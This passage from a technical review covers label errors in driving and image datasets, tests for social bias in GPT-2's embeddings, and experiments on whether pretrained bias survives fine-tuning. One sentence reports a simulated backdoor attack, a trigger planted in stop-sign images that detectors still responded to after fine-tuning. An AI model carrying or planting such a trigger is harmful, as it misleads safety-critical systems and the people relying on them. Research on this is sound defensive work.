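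Fixy can only suggest objects that its detector finds. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by having people search each of 1,497 KITTI images to relabel the pedestrians. Annotators first marked every human they could see. For each box, eleven people then answered whether it showed a real human, and eleven answered what the person was doing, with extra votes where they disagreed. The votes gave each box a probability of containing a pedestrian.

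The original labels included 896 pedestrians in these images. Penquitt and colleagues left out people less than 25 pixels tall and those mostly inside the areas that KITTI marks "don't care", where its annotators deliberately labelled nothing. Even so, the original labels missed 228 pedestrians and had badly fitting boxes for 156 more. The number of missing pedestrians ranges from 42 to 683, depending on the definition. The paper's main claim, that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate, is based on 97 missing people and 109 badly fitting boxes, counting only those with a probability of at least 0.8.

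*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) extended the work to vehicles and three more datasets. Correcting the labels increased the number of boxes by 60% in KITTI but only by about 5% in Cityscapes. In KITTI, boxes for pedestrians increased from 4,487 to 7,381 and boxes for seated people from 222 to 1,030. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports that a similar correction of 97 KITTI images increased the number of boxes from 566 to 955.

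The 60% figure overstates how careless KITTI's annotators were, because the new labels also cover the "don't care" areas. In the larger part of the dataset, 17,371 boxes were missing, 4,933 of them outside those areas. Only 425 of those were for objects at least 40 pixels tall. Most of the missing objects were therefore small in the image, and so usually far away. They matter less for an emergency stop but still affect training.

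Relabelling doesn't produce perfect data. In a sample of images, expert reviewers found that the new KITTI labels still missed 11.6% of visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the original ones. Low-quality relabelling can even introduce more errors than it removes, as Penquitt and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments.

### How errors affect training and testing

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes random label noise from noise that depends on the image. Accidental slips are random, such as when one of the five annotators in the driving audit apparently swapped the labels of a pedestrian and a cyclist. With enough examples, a network can largely average out such mistakes, because they aren't tied to any particular kind of image.

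But even random errors can be serious for a rare group. Suppose a dataset has 9,900 adults and 100 children, and annotators mislabel 1% of each group at random. They mark 99 adults as children and one child as an adult. Half of the 198 people labelled "child" are adults, although 99% of all the labels are correct.

Systematic errors depend on what the image shows. If annotators regularly mark short adults as children, a network can learn to do the same. Suggested labels can also cause systematic errors. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects, the average vote for that class was 16.8 percentage points higher than without the suggestion. They found little or no such effect in KITTI, probably because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart than cups and bowls.

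If annotators don't draw a box around a pedestrian, standard detector training treats that area as background unless the dataset marks it to be ignored. Training then penalises the network for detecting the person. The omission therefore removes an example of a pedestrian and adds a false example of background. These omissions aren't random, because annotators mostly miss people who are small, partly hidden or in a crowd.

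If annotators leave some children unboxed in the test set as well as the training set, the test understates how many children the detector misses. Suppose the test images show 50 children and annotators boxed 40 of them. A detector finds 36 of those 40 but only 2 of the other 10. Its measured miss rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%, but it missed 12 of the 50 children, or 24%. The test also counts the two unboxed children the detector found as false alarms, so a developer who adjusted the detector to reduce false alarms would be training it to ignore these children.

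On KITTI, RT-DETR-L, a detector fine-tuned on that dataset, had an average precision of 78.5% with the original labels and 27.3% with the new ones. Grounding DINO, a more general detector that searches for objects named in text, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and from fourth of six detectors to first, probably because many of its apparent false alarms were real objects. These results are hard to reconcile with Penquitt and colleagues' statement that model rankings remained largely stable across their four datasets. Part of the change in scores must come from the "don't care" areas, so the original scores still measured how well a detector found the objects that KITTI's annotators had chosen to label.

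Annotators may well miss children more often than adults, because children appear smaller. The relabelled KITTI data can't confirm this, because its classes include "pedestrian" and "person sitting" but don't separate children from adults.

### What caption writers leave out and add

Caption writers decide for themselves what to mention, so omissions are normal. Misra and colleagues compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 kinds of object and found that writers mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. Many of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. Writers also leave out what they consider typical, so they mention the color of a yellow scooter but not of a yellow banana. Misra and colleagues call this reporting bias.

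A model trained on captions learns what people mention, which is not the same as what is in the picture. Misra and colleagues separated the two by training one classifier to estimate whether an object is present and another to estimate whether a person would mention it:

p(mentioned) = p(mentioned | present) × p(present) + p(mentioned | absent) × p(absent)

Suppose that a bicycle is present with probability 0.9, that caption writers mention half of the bicycles they see, and that they never mention one that isn't there. A model trained directly on captions would output about 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the probability that a bicycle is mentioned. A separate classifier for whether a bicycle is present can output 0.9. On COCO, this method raised the average precision for predicting caption words from 34.0% to 36.3%, and on tagged photographs from Flickr it doubled the performance of the basic classifier.

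Captions of driving scenes probably have the same gaps. An annotator who explains that a car stopped for a red light has no reason to mention a wheelchair user waiting on the pavement.

Caption writers also add things that the picture doesn't show. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) describes "unwarranted gender inferences" in COCO captions, and credits van Miltenburg with an earlier discussion of bias in Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs. For example, a writer might call a cyclist "a man" when a helmet and a thick coat hide every clue to the person's gender. The annotators in the driving audit could choose "unclear" for such a person, but a caption writer has to think of writing "a person". If writers usually guess "man" for motorcyclists and "woman" for people pushing prams, a captioning model can learn that pattern.

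### Person labels in ImageNet

Some labels should not have been available to annotators. ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and asked crowd workers to select the web pictures that fitted each category. They had removed categories whose WordNet definitions were marked as offensive, but many other offensive categories remained, including racial and sexual slurs.

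Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed all 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet dataset. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them as unsafe, either because the word itself was offensive or because applying it to a stranger could be offensive, as with religion or sexual orientation. These categories contained about 600,000 pictures, roughly half of those in the person categories. The researchers planned to remove all 1,593. They acknowledged that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and were preparing a way for the public to report more categories.

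Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 of the 1,239 remaining person categories could be recognised from a picture. Nobody can see that a stranger is a philanthropist, for example, so workers selecting pictures for that label must rely on their idea of what a philanthropist looks like. Yang and colleagues recommended training vision models on only those 158 categories.

This clean-up would have little effect on most networks pretrained on ImageNet, because developers usually train them on a subset of 1,000 categories that includes only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

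## Tests for social bias in GPT-2's embeddings

GPT-2 learned from unlabelled web text, so any social bias in its embeddings comes from what people wrote, which pages OpenAI chose to collect, and how training turned those pages into numbers.

### The training text

OpenAI built its collection, WebText, from links posted on Reddit, a site where members share and vote on links in themed forums called subreddits. It kept the text of about 8 million linked pages. According to GPT-2's model card, OpenAI excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. OpenAI has released only part of WebText, so other researchers built an open copy in a similar way, using links from posts with a popularity score of at least 3.

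*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) used a classifier to score the toxicity of documents in WebText and its open copy from 0 to 1. Despite OpenAI's blocklist, 4.3% of WebText scored 0.5 or more, about twice the share in the open copy. Only the open copy has records of where its links came from, so WebText's sources can be traced only for the documents that are in both collections, of which there are at least 2.3 million. Of these, at least 63,000 had appeared on subreddits that Reddit has banned or quarantined, and at least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed reliability ratings.

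The toxicity classifier depends heavily on offensive words, so it can miss stereotypes in polite text, such as a page that assumes every nurse is a woman. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) looked for stereotypes more directly by counting pronouns in the 250,000 WebText documents that OpenAI had released. About 299,000 sentences contained "he", "him" or "his", and 95,500 contained "she", "her" or "hers". Sentences with male pronouns were about twice as likely to mention a stereotypically male occupation (2.35%) as a stereotypically female one (1.13%). Sentences with female pronouns mentioned stereotypically male occupations (1.55%) nearly as often as stereotypically female ones (1.74%).

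Learning these patterns helps a network predict the next word in such text. Researchers have mostly used an association test to check whether GPT-2 learned them.

### The word association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced this test in 2017 for older models, which store a single embedding for each word. They based it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words such as "flower" and "pleasant".

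The test needs four lists of words. Two of them, X and Y, are the targets, such as men's names and women's names. The other two, A and B, are the attributes, such as words about careers and words about family. For each target word w, the researcher calculates how much closer it is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d then compares the two target lists:

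d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is an example with invented cosines.

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Paul | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mark | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Lisa | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Donna | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

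The men's names have a mean s of 0.20 and the women's names a mean of 0. The standard deviation of all six values is about 0.16, so d is about 1.3. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A negative d would mean the women's names were closer to the career words.

With only six names, a difference this large could be due to chance. A permutation test estimates how likely that is by ignoring which names belong to men and regrouping them in every possible way. There are 20 ways to choose three names out of six. For each one, the researcher adds up s for the chosen names and subtracts the sum for the rest. The real grouping gives 0.60 − 0.00 = 0.60. Only one other grouping, with Amy in Mark's place, gives more, at 0.65 − (−0.05) = 0.70. The p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. Tan and Celis required 0.01, so they would not have counted this effect as significant despite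 its size. The original tests have at least eight words in each list, which allows at least 12,870 groupings.

### Adapting the test to GPT-2

Because GPT-2's embedding of "John" changes with the words before it, researchers have to decide which sentences to use and which token's embedding to extract.

Tan and Celis compared three ways to get an embedding for a word. The simplest is to give the model the word alone. The second, which May and colleagues had introduced, puts the word into a bland sentence such as "This is John" and uses one embedding for the whole sentence. For GPT-2, this is the embedding of the last token, the only one that the model computes from the entire sentence. Tan and Celis added the third, which uses the same sentences but takes the embedding of the word itself.

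Researchers ran 92 tests on GPT-2's two smaller versions, with 117 million and 345 million parameters. In the smaller one, 32% of the tests found a significant stereotypical association, and in the larger one, 23%. Chance alone would produce about 1%. In both versions, 42% of the race tests were significant, compared with 24% of the gender tests in the smaller version and 15% in the larger. GloVe, an older model with one embedding per word, had a rate of 58%.

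The individual results are much less consistent. Each cell in the table gives the effect size for the 117-million-parameter version, then the 345-million-parameter version. A positive value matches the stereotype or, for instruments and weapons, the common view that instruments are more pleasant than weapons.

| Association | Word alone | Whole sentence | Word in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons: pleasant, unpleasant | −0.59 / +0.78 | +0.90 / +0.65 | −0.49 / +0.13 |
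| Men's and women's names: career, family | −0.25 / −0.27 | +0.27 / +0.25 | +0.39 / −0.26 |
| Men's and women's names: stereotyped occupations | +0.76 / +0.46 | 0.00 / −0.27 | +0.27 / +0.43 |
| European and African American names: pleasant, unpleasant | +1.34 / +0.54 | −0.14 / −0.30 | +0.63 / +1.22 |
| European American men's and African American women's names: pleasant, unpleasant | +1.64 / +0.77 | −0.56 / −0.78 | −0.43 / +0.16 |

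The same model can look strongly biased against African American names, or slightly biased in their favour, depending on which token the researcher picks. Across six contextual models, including both versions of GPT-2, Tan and Celis found 93 cases with a significant effect for the whole sentence or for the word in it. Both were significant in only 35 of these. They recommend testing both, and warn that a lack of significant results doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

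They also tested whether bias is worse for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. It was worse for single words in the smaller GPT-2. Comparing names, the effect was 1.06 between European American men and women, 1.43 between European and African American men, and 1.64 between European American men and African American women. But for words in sentences, all three effects were negative.

These results are harder to interpret because the permutation test was one-sided, so it could only detect associations that match the stereotype. Tan and Celis note that none of the negative effects were significant, but they could hardly have been with this test. One was as large as −1.34, for single words in a test pairing European and African American names with career and family.

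The other problem is specific to models that process text from left to right. When GPT-2 split a name into several tokens, Tan and Celis used the embedding of the first token. If the model splits "Shanice" into "Shan" and "ice", the embedding of "Shan" contains no information about "ice". GPT-2 is more likely to split names that are rare in its training text, and African American names may well be rarer there. Some of the measured differences between groups could therefore come from how the model splits their names.

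### Ten thousand sets of sentences

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the bland sentences with real ones containing the test words, which they collected from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. In each of 10,000 rounds, they chose a random sentence for every word, extracted the word's embedding from the model's last layer, and calculated an effect size. When a model split a word into several tokens, they used the last token's embedding, which avoids the "Shan" problem.

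They then combined the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average:

combined effect = sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) / sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within round i, and σ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between sets of sentences. Rounds with lower variance get more weight.

The table compares the smallest GPT-2 with ELMo and BERT, two other language models of the time.

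| Association | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| European and African American names: pleasant, unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Men's and women's names: career, family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Young and old people's names: pleasant, unpleasant | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

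Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 was the least biased of the models they tested. They suggest that its embeddings depend so heavily on context that general stereotypes fade.

The first two rows give reason to doubt this. They contain no social groups and check whether the test works, since nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects and musical instruments to weapons. ELMo and BERT pass easily. GPT-2 barely shows the expected preference for flowers, and its result for instruments and weapons is reversed. GPT-2 is unlikely to have learned from 8 million web pages that weapons are more pleasant than musical instruments. It is more likely that the test doesn't measure GPT-2's associations properly, in which case its low scores for race and gender don't show that it lacks those biases.

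GPT-2's scores could also change sign with the choice of sentences or stereotypes. When Guo and Caliskan used one fixed set of sentences for all the models, its score for European and African American names changed from −0.19 to +0.09. In a test comparing Mexican American women with European American men, GPT-2 scored +0.38 with a full list of stereotypes, but −0.32 when they dropped the stereotypes that also apply to women or to Mexican Americans in general.

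Nearly all of the p-values are tiny, many below 10⁻³⁰, but they are less meaningful than they seem because the researchers chose the number of rounds, and more rounds produce smaller p-values for the same effect. Even an effect of −0.01 for mathematics and the arts counted as significant.

### Why cosine similarity can mislead

The arrangement of GPT-2's embeddings probably explains much of this. The very high cosines that Ethayarajh measured between random words mean that the embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) confirmed this with 1,000 random words and reports far more crowding in GPT-2 than in BERT. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports severe crowding in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, but not in the two larger ones. The association tests above all used the small and medium versions.

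Crowding alone would not spoil the test. If every cosine were higher by the same amount, the increase would cancel out, because s is the difference between two averages. But the effect size does not depend on the scale of s, so if every s in the example with John and Donna were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.3. When all the cosines lie between 0.98 and 1, the test turns tiny differences into large effects, so the source of those differences matters a great deal.

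In GPT-2, cosine similarities between embeddings come mostly from a few of the numbers in each embedding. Suppose two words have the embeddings (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.9999, although their second and third entries have nothing in common. Any meaning in those two entries would have almost no effect on the cosine.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls the few embedding entries that dominate cosine similarity "rogue dimensions". The researchers computed cosines between pairs of tokens from Wikipedia using the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 entries each. They then removed the three entries that contributed most and recomputed the cosines. In the input layer, the new cosines accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the old ones. In the last layer, they accounted for only 23%, so three of the 768 entries had largely determined which tokens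 looked similar there.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2 mostly doesn't rely on these entries to predict text, which makes their effect on the cosines more of a problem. When they set each entry to zero in turn, the entries that dominated the cosines did not dominate the changes in the model's predictions. Across the models they studied, the rogue entries were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Guo and Caliskan took the words in their test from random places in Reddit comments, so the test may have partly measured each word's position.

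A simple correction is to standardise the embeddings. For each entry, the researcher subtracts its average over many words and divides by its standard deviation, so that no entry can dominate:

corrected entry = (original entry − average) / standard deviation

After this correction, cosines agreed better with human judgements of how similar two words are, and the later layers no longer looked worse than the earlier ones. Tan and Celis, and Guo and Caliskan, both calculated cosines from uncorrected embeddings. Repeating their tests with standardised embeddings would take little work, and the flowers-and-insects test would show whether standardising had helped.

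### From training text to generated text

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) object to giving a contextual model a single bias score. A model's embeddings for newspaper articles and for a misogynistic forum will have different biases, so researchers have to specify which text they measured. They also argue that bias is always relative to some reference, such as equal treatment, the actual workforce or the training data.

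Their own measure first estimates how often an occupation goes with each group. For text, they take three-sentence passages that mention the occupation, and count a passage as female if it contains a word from a list of female words and none from a list of male words. If 70 passages about pilots are male and 30 are female, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. The distance from an equal split is |0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5| = 0.4.

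To test embeddings, the researchers use a simple classifier, called a probe, instead of cosines. People first read a sample of passages and label the gender associated with the occupation in each one. The researchers then train the probe to predict these labels from the model's embedding of the occupation word, and count its predictions on new passages. Unlike a cosine, a probe can learn to give a rogue entry little weight.

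Bommasani and Liang used these methods to compare GPT-2's training data, the last-layer embeddings of its medium version, and 250,000 texts that the model had generated without a prompt. The embeddings showed more gender bias than the training data, while the generated text showed marginally less. The largest shift from data to embeddings was 0.176. In all eight comparisons they report, the score shifted in the opposite direction from embeddings to generated text.

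They infer that GPT-2 has biases that do not appear in its open-ended text. If so, a developer who checked only generated text could miss associations that appear after fine-tuning, although testing whether they do would require separate experiments.

The finding about generated text is firmer because the researchers scored both sets of text with the same automatic count. They scored the embeddings with a probe trained on human labels, which can give quite different results from the count. On English Wikipedia, "nurse" leaned towards women by 0.373 in the human labels and by 0.097 in the count. That gap is larger than any of the shifts between GPT-2's data and its embeddings, so some of the apparent amplification may come from the change of method.

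The choice of measure can also change whether an attempt to reduce bias appears to have worked. Bommasani and Liang checked eight cases in which other researchers had tried to debias older word embeddings. Bias had generally fallen by the measure each method was designed to improve, but it had fallen in only one case by Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

### Changing one word inside the network

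A probe can detect an association that the model never uses. To find out which associations GPT-2 uses, researchers have to change something and see whether its predictions change.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, began with prompts such as "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect of the change as

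total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

They averaged this over 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence patterns with 169 occupations. The average was 112 for the small GPT-2 and 225 for the largest. It was 0.12 for an untrained network of the same design with random values, so the effect comes from training.

The total effect measures more than bias, because it also rises when a model correctly becomes more certain that a man is "he". If the ratio for "man" doubled and the ratio for "nurse" stayed the same, the total effect would double too, although the model would be no more biased about nurses.

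A second set of prompts avoids this problem. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and measured how much the model's preference between the two continuations changed. Either person could be a man or a woman, so the preference should change little in a model without stereotypes. The effect grew from 0.25 in the small GPT-2 to 0.77 in the medium version and 1.05 in the largest.

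Tan and Celis found fewer significant associations in the medium version of GPT-2 than in the small one, whereas the predictions suggest that bias increased with size. These results conflict only if both methods measure the same thing. The predictions are better evidence, given the problems with cosine similarity.

Vig and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They kept the original prompt but gave one part the values it would have had with the altered prompt. If the prediction changed, that part helped carry the effect. They tried this with attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. The small GPT-2 has 144 of them, and changing ten had the same effect as changing them all. The first six of those ten were in layers 4 and 5.

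For individual neurons, the strongest effects were in the input embeddings and the first layer. Part of the association between "nurse" and "she" is therefore present before GPT-2 processes any of the surrounding sentence. Both results suggest that the last layer, which Guo and Caliskan used, is a poor place to look for bias.

If bias is concentrated in a few components, it might seem possible to remove them. More recent work makes this look unlikely.

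### Successors to GPT-2

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to two versions of GPT-2 and to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They studied a broader bias than gender, using 660 prompts that describe people with various identities, such as a religion or a profession, as either "we" or "they". The researchers scored the models' continuations using a list of words that people had rated for happiness.

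All four models produced more positive text about "us" than about "them". In continuations of 30 tokens, the small GPT-2 averaged 0.227 for "us" and 0.168 for "them", a gap of 0.059. Llama 3, a much larger and newer model, had almost the same gap, at 0.057. Llama 2 had the largest gap, at 0.108, which matters a little more for driving because many driving models use members of the Llama family. The gap isn't evidence of hostility to any particular group, though, since people presumably also write more warmly about "us" in ordinary text.

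Prama and colleagues then ranked the connections between components by how much each seemed to contribute to the bias. In Llama 3, disrupting the top 1% lowered the bias score by 36%, compared with 10% for the same number of random connections. In the small GPT-2, the reductions were only 3.2% for the top connections and 1.6% for random ones. The disruption also made the models much worse at judging grammar, completing everyday descriptions and predicting ordinary text, so some of the reduction in bias may come from this general loss of ability.

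The claim that the bias is localised in a few connections seems too strong for GPT-2. Keeping only the 30 highest-ranked connections in the small version changed its score for positivity towards "us", originally 0.277, by 0.168, so those connections alone clearly don't reproduce the bias.

Fine-tuning can also change which parts of a model carry a bias. After Prama and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on the works of Shakespeare, 92% of its 300 most important connections for positivity towards "us" were still in the top 300, compared with 2% for Llama 2. A developer who located a bias in Llama 2 and then fine-tuned the model on driving data would have to search again. Prama and colleagues report that *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) found similar shifts for gender and demographic bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and that the components involved overlapped with those the models need for other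 tasks.

Work on other models broadly agrees with Vig and colleagues about where in a model to look for bias. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), which examines whether step-by-step reasoning reduces gender bias, cites studies in which only a small subset of attention heads behaved in a markedly stereotypical way. It also reports that social biases are easiest to detect in a model's middle layers.

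Outsiders can run such tests only on models whose embeddings they can access. Guo and Caliskan had access to GPT-3 in 2020 but could not test it, because OpenAI's interface did not provide embeddings. For closed models, researchers have to rely on the text a model generates or on the probabilities it assigns to words, if the interface provides them. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of association tests, includes one that compares word probabilities instead of embeddings. Bommasani and Liang's count needs only generated text, and by 2022 it was part of HELM, a benchmark that covered more than 30 language models.

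## Experiments on whether bias passes to downstream models

A bias in a pretrained model affects a car only if it remains after fine-tuning. To test whether it does, researchers change the pretrained model or its pretraining data, fine-tune each version in the same way, and compare the resulting models.

### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) created a bias that would be easy to recognise later by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained a network on the altered collection, then adapted it to other image collections, none of which contained the square. They then added the square to test images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how often its answer became wrong.

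The square caused more errors in a network pretrained on images containing it than in one pretrained on the original ImageNet. The effect was strongest when the researchers froze the pretrained network and retrained only its last layer. It was weaker when they fine-tuned every layer, and most of the other network designs they tried were then fairly resistant. Putting the square on more of the dog pictures made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but didn't predict how much of the bias passed to the downstream model.

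They also tried to remove the bias by randomly adding the square to fine-tuning images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. This worked when they fine-tuned every layer, but some of the bias remained when they kept layers frozen.

A very simple classifier shows how a bias can survive fine-tuning. Suppose it represents each image by three numbers, the last of which is 1 if there is a yellow square and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. After each training image, the weights change as follows:

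change in weights = −(learning rate) × (prediction − correct label) × image

If no fine-tuning image has a yellow square, the last number is always 0, so the last weight never changes. If pretraining set that weight to 3, a yellow square will still add 3 to the score after fine-tuning.

Deep networks are more complicated, but Salman and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary features. They trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, none with people. The network was still more likely to label a picture "dog" if it included a person, even when they had fine-tuned every layer.

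In a similar test with faces, the first training set had 4,000 old men and 1,000 young men, but 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women. The network learned to associate men with old age. It kept this association after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women. With frozen layers, it also kept the association after the researchers added men of both ages to the fine-tuning set. It is unclear how thorough that correction was, because the main text describes the set as half men, while the appendix gives 20% men for the plotted result.

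Salman and colleagues also found biases that nobody had planted. A network pretrained on the ordinary ImageNet associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". They fine-tuned this network on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, and then overlaid the pattern on the test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was unaffected.

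Gu and colleagues, whom Salman and colleagues cite, ran the experiment closest to driving. They planted a trigger in a set of stop-sign pictures, and detectors still responded to it after fine-tuning. This was a simulated attack, so it doesn't show how often accidental biases survive in traffic-sign detectors.

### When fine-tuning data overwrites a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. Using CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they trained one network to distinguish men from women and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise 11 other features, then compared how often the network wrongly reported each feature in women and in men.

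For seven of the 11 features, the network pretrained on gender ended up no more biased than the controls. It was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Bias was more likely to transfer when the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to learn than gender, or when there were few fine-tuning images. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

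The bias was also fairly easy to correct. In one test, only 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes belonged to women. The researchers increased this share in the fine-tuning data, either by collecting more pictures or by giving more weight to the ones they had, and left the test data unchanged. The table shows the results for a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random face with the feature than to a random one without it. The gap is the difference between the false positive rates for men and women, in percentage points.

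| Women's share of fine-tuning examples | AUC, more pictures | Gap, more pictures | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

The best fine-tuning set was therefore less skewed than the data the classifier would be used on. A developer who gave the fine-tuning set the same proportions as those found on the street could miss this improvement.

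Wang and Russakovsky got similar results for objects that look different around the world. They compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection. They fine-tuned both on 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs, and the rest from COCO. On new Dollar Street images, the ImageNet network was 8.4% accurate and the GeoDE network 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 26 images, increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

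Adding 13 more suitable images to the fine-tuning data helped more than using a different pretraining collection, so fine-tuning data seems like an easy remedy. The result doesn't show that the effect of pretraining had disappeared, because the GeoDE network used for comparison had the original 10% and might also have improved with 20%.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because they fine-tuned every layer. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the association between people and dogs remained after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning images also differed. Wang and Russakovsky's faces included both men and women, so a network that relied on gender would make mistakes during fine-tuning that training could correct. Salman and colleagues' pictures of dogs and cats contained no people, so relying on the presence of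 people caused no mistakes.

### Removing bias from a language model first

If bias passes from a pretrained language model to a downstream model, removing it before fine-tuning should make the downstream model fairer. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. They fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from a set of more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The resulting classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

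Before fine-tuning, the researchers applied an algorithm that removes a bias-related component from the embeddings. This reduced RoBERTa's tendency to associate occupations with particular pronouns, but the gap for surgeons barely changed. They also replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, which removed everything RoBERTa had learned. The gaps across occupations still stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93.

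Most of the bias therefore came from the biographies. When Steed and colleagues accounted for how many biographies in each occupation used "she", RoBERTa's original bias explained little of what remained. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's relative success rate for women. Reducing the original bias by as much as the algorithm had for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that rate.

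Their second task produced clearer evidence that pretraining matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments using almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and even labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. When the researchers removed every mention of the groups from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's pattern of bias hardly changed (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93). For a model without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09.

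This resembles the experiment with dogs and people. When the fine-tuning data has no examples of a group, the model keeps the associations it learned earlier. Deleting mentions of the group also removed the harmless examples that could have corrected those associations.

Unlike Wang and Russakovsky, Steed and colleagues found that rebalancing the fine-tuning data barely changed a pretrained model's bias. They rebalanced it by selecting equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation. They suggest that equal counts don't change how people write about men and women in the same job. For example, biographies of male and female nurses could still emphasise different things, and a language model can learn from those differences.

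Reducing bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning it for a task can still help in some cases. Steed and colleagues cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, as evidence that an extra round of fine-tuning to reduce bias can also reduce it in later tasks. This works better than removing one component of the model's embeddings, possibly because it changes more of the model.

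### Do embedding scores predict bias in use?

Association tests on GPT-2 are easier to run than tests of a finished application, but they are useful to a developer only if they predict how the application will behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked whether such tests do so across hundreds of models. They used word2vec and fastText, two older methods that give each word a single embedding. They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training, then froze the embeddings and trained other networks to use them.

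The two tasks were coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each task, the researchers compared the score on the association test with the difference in the application's performance between groups.

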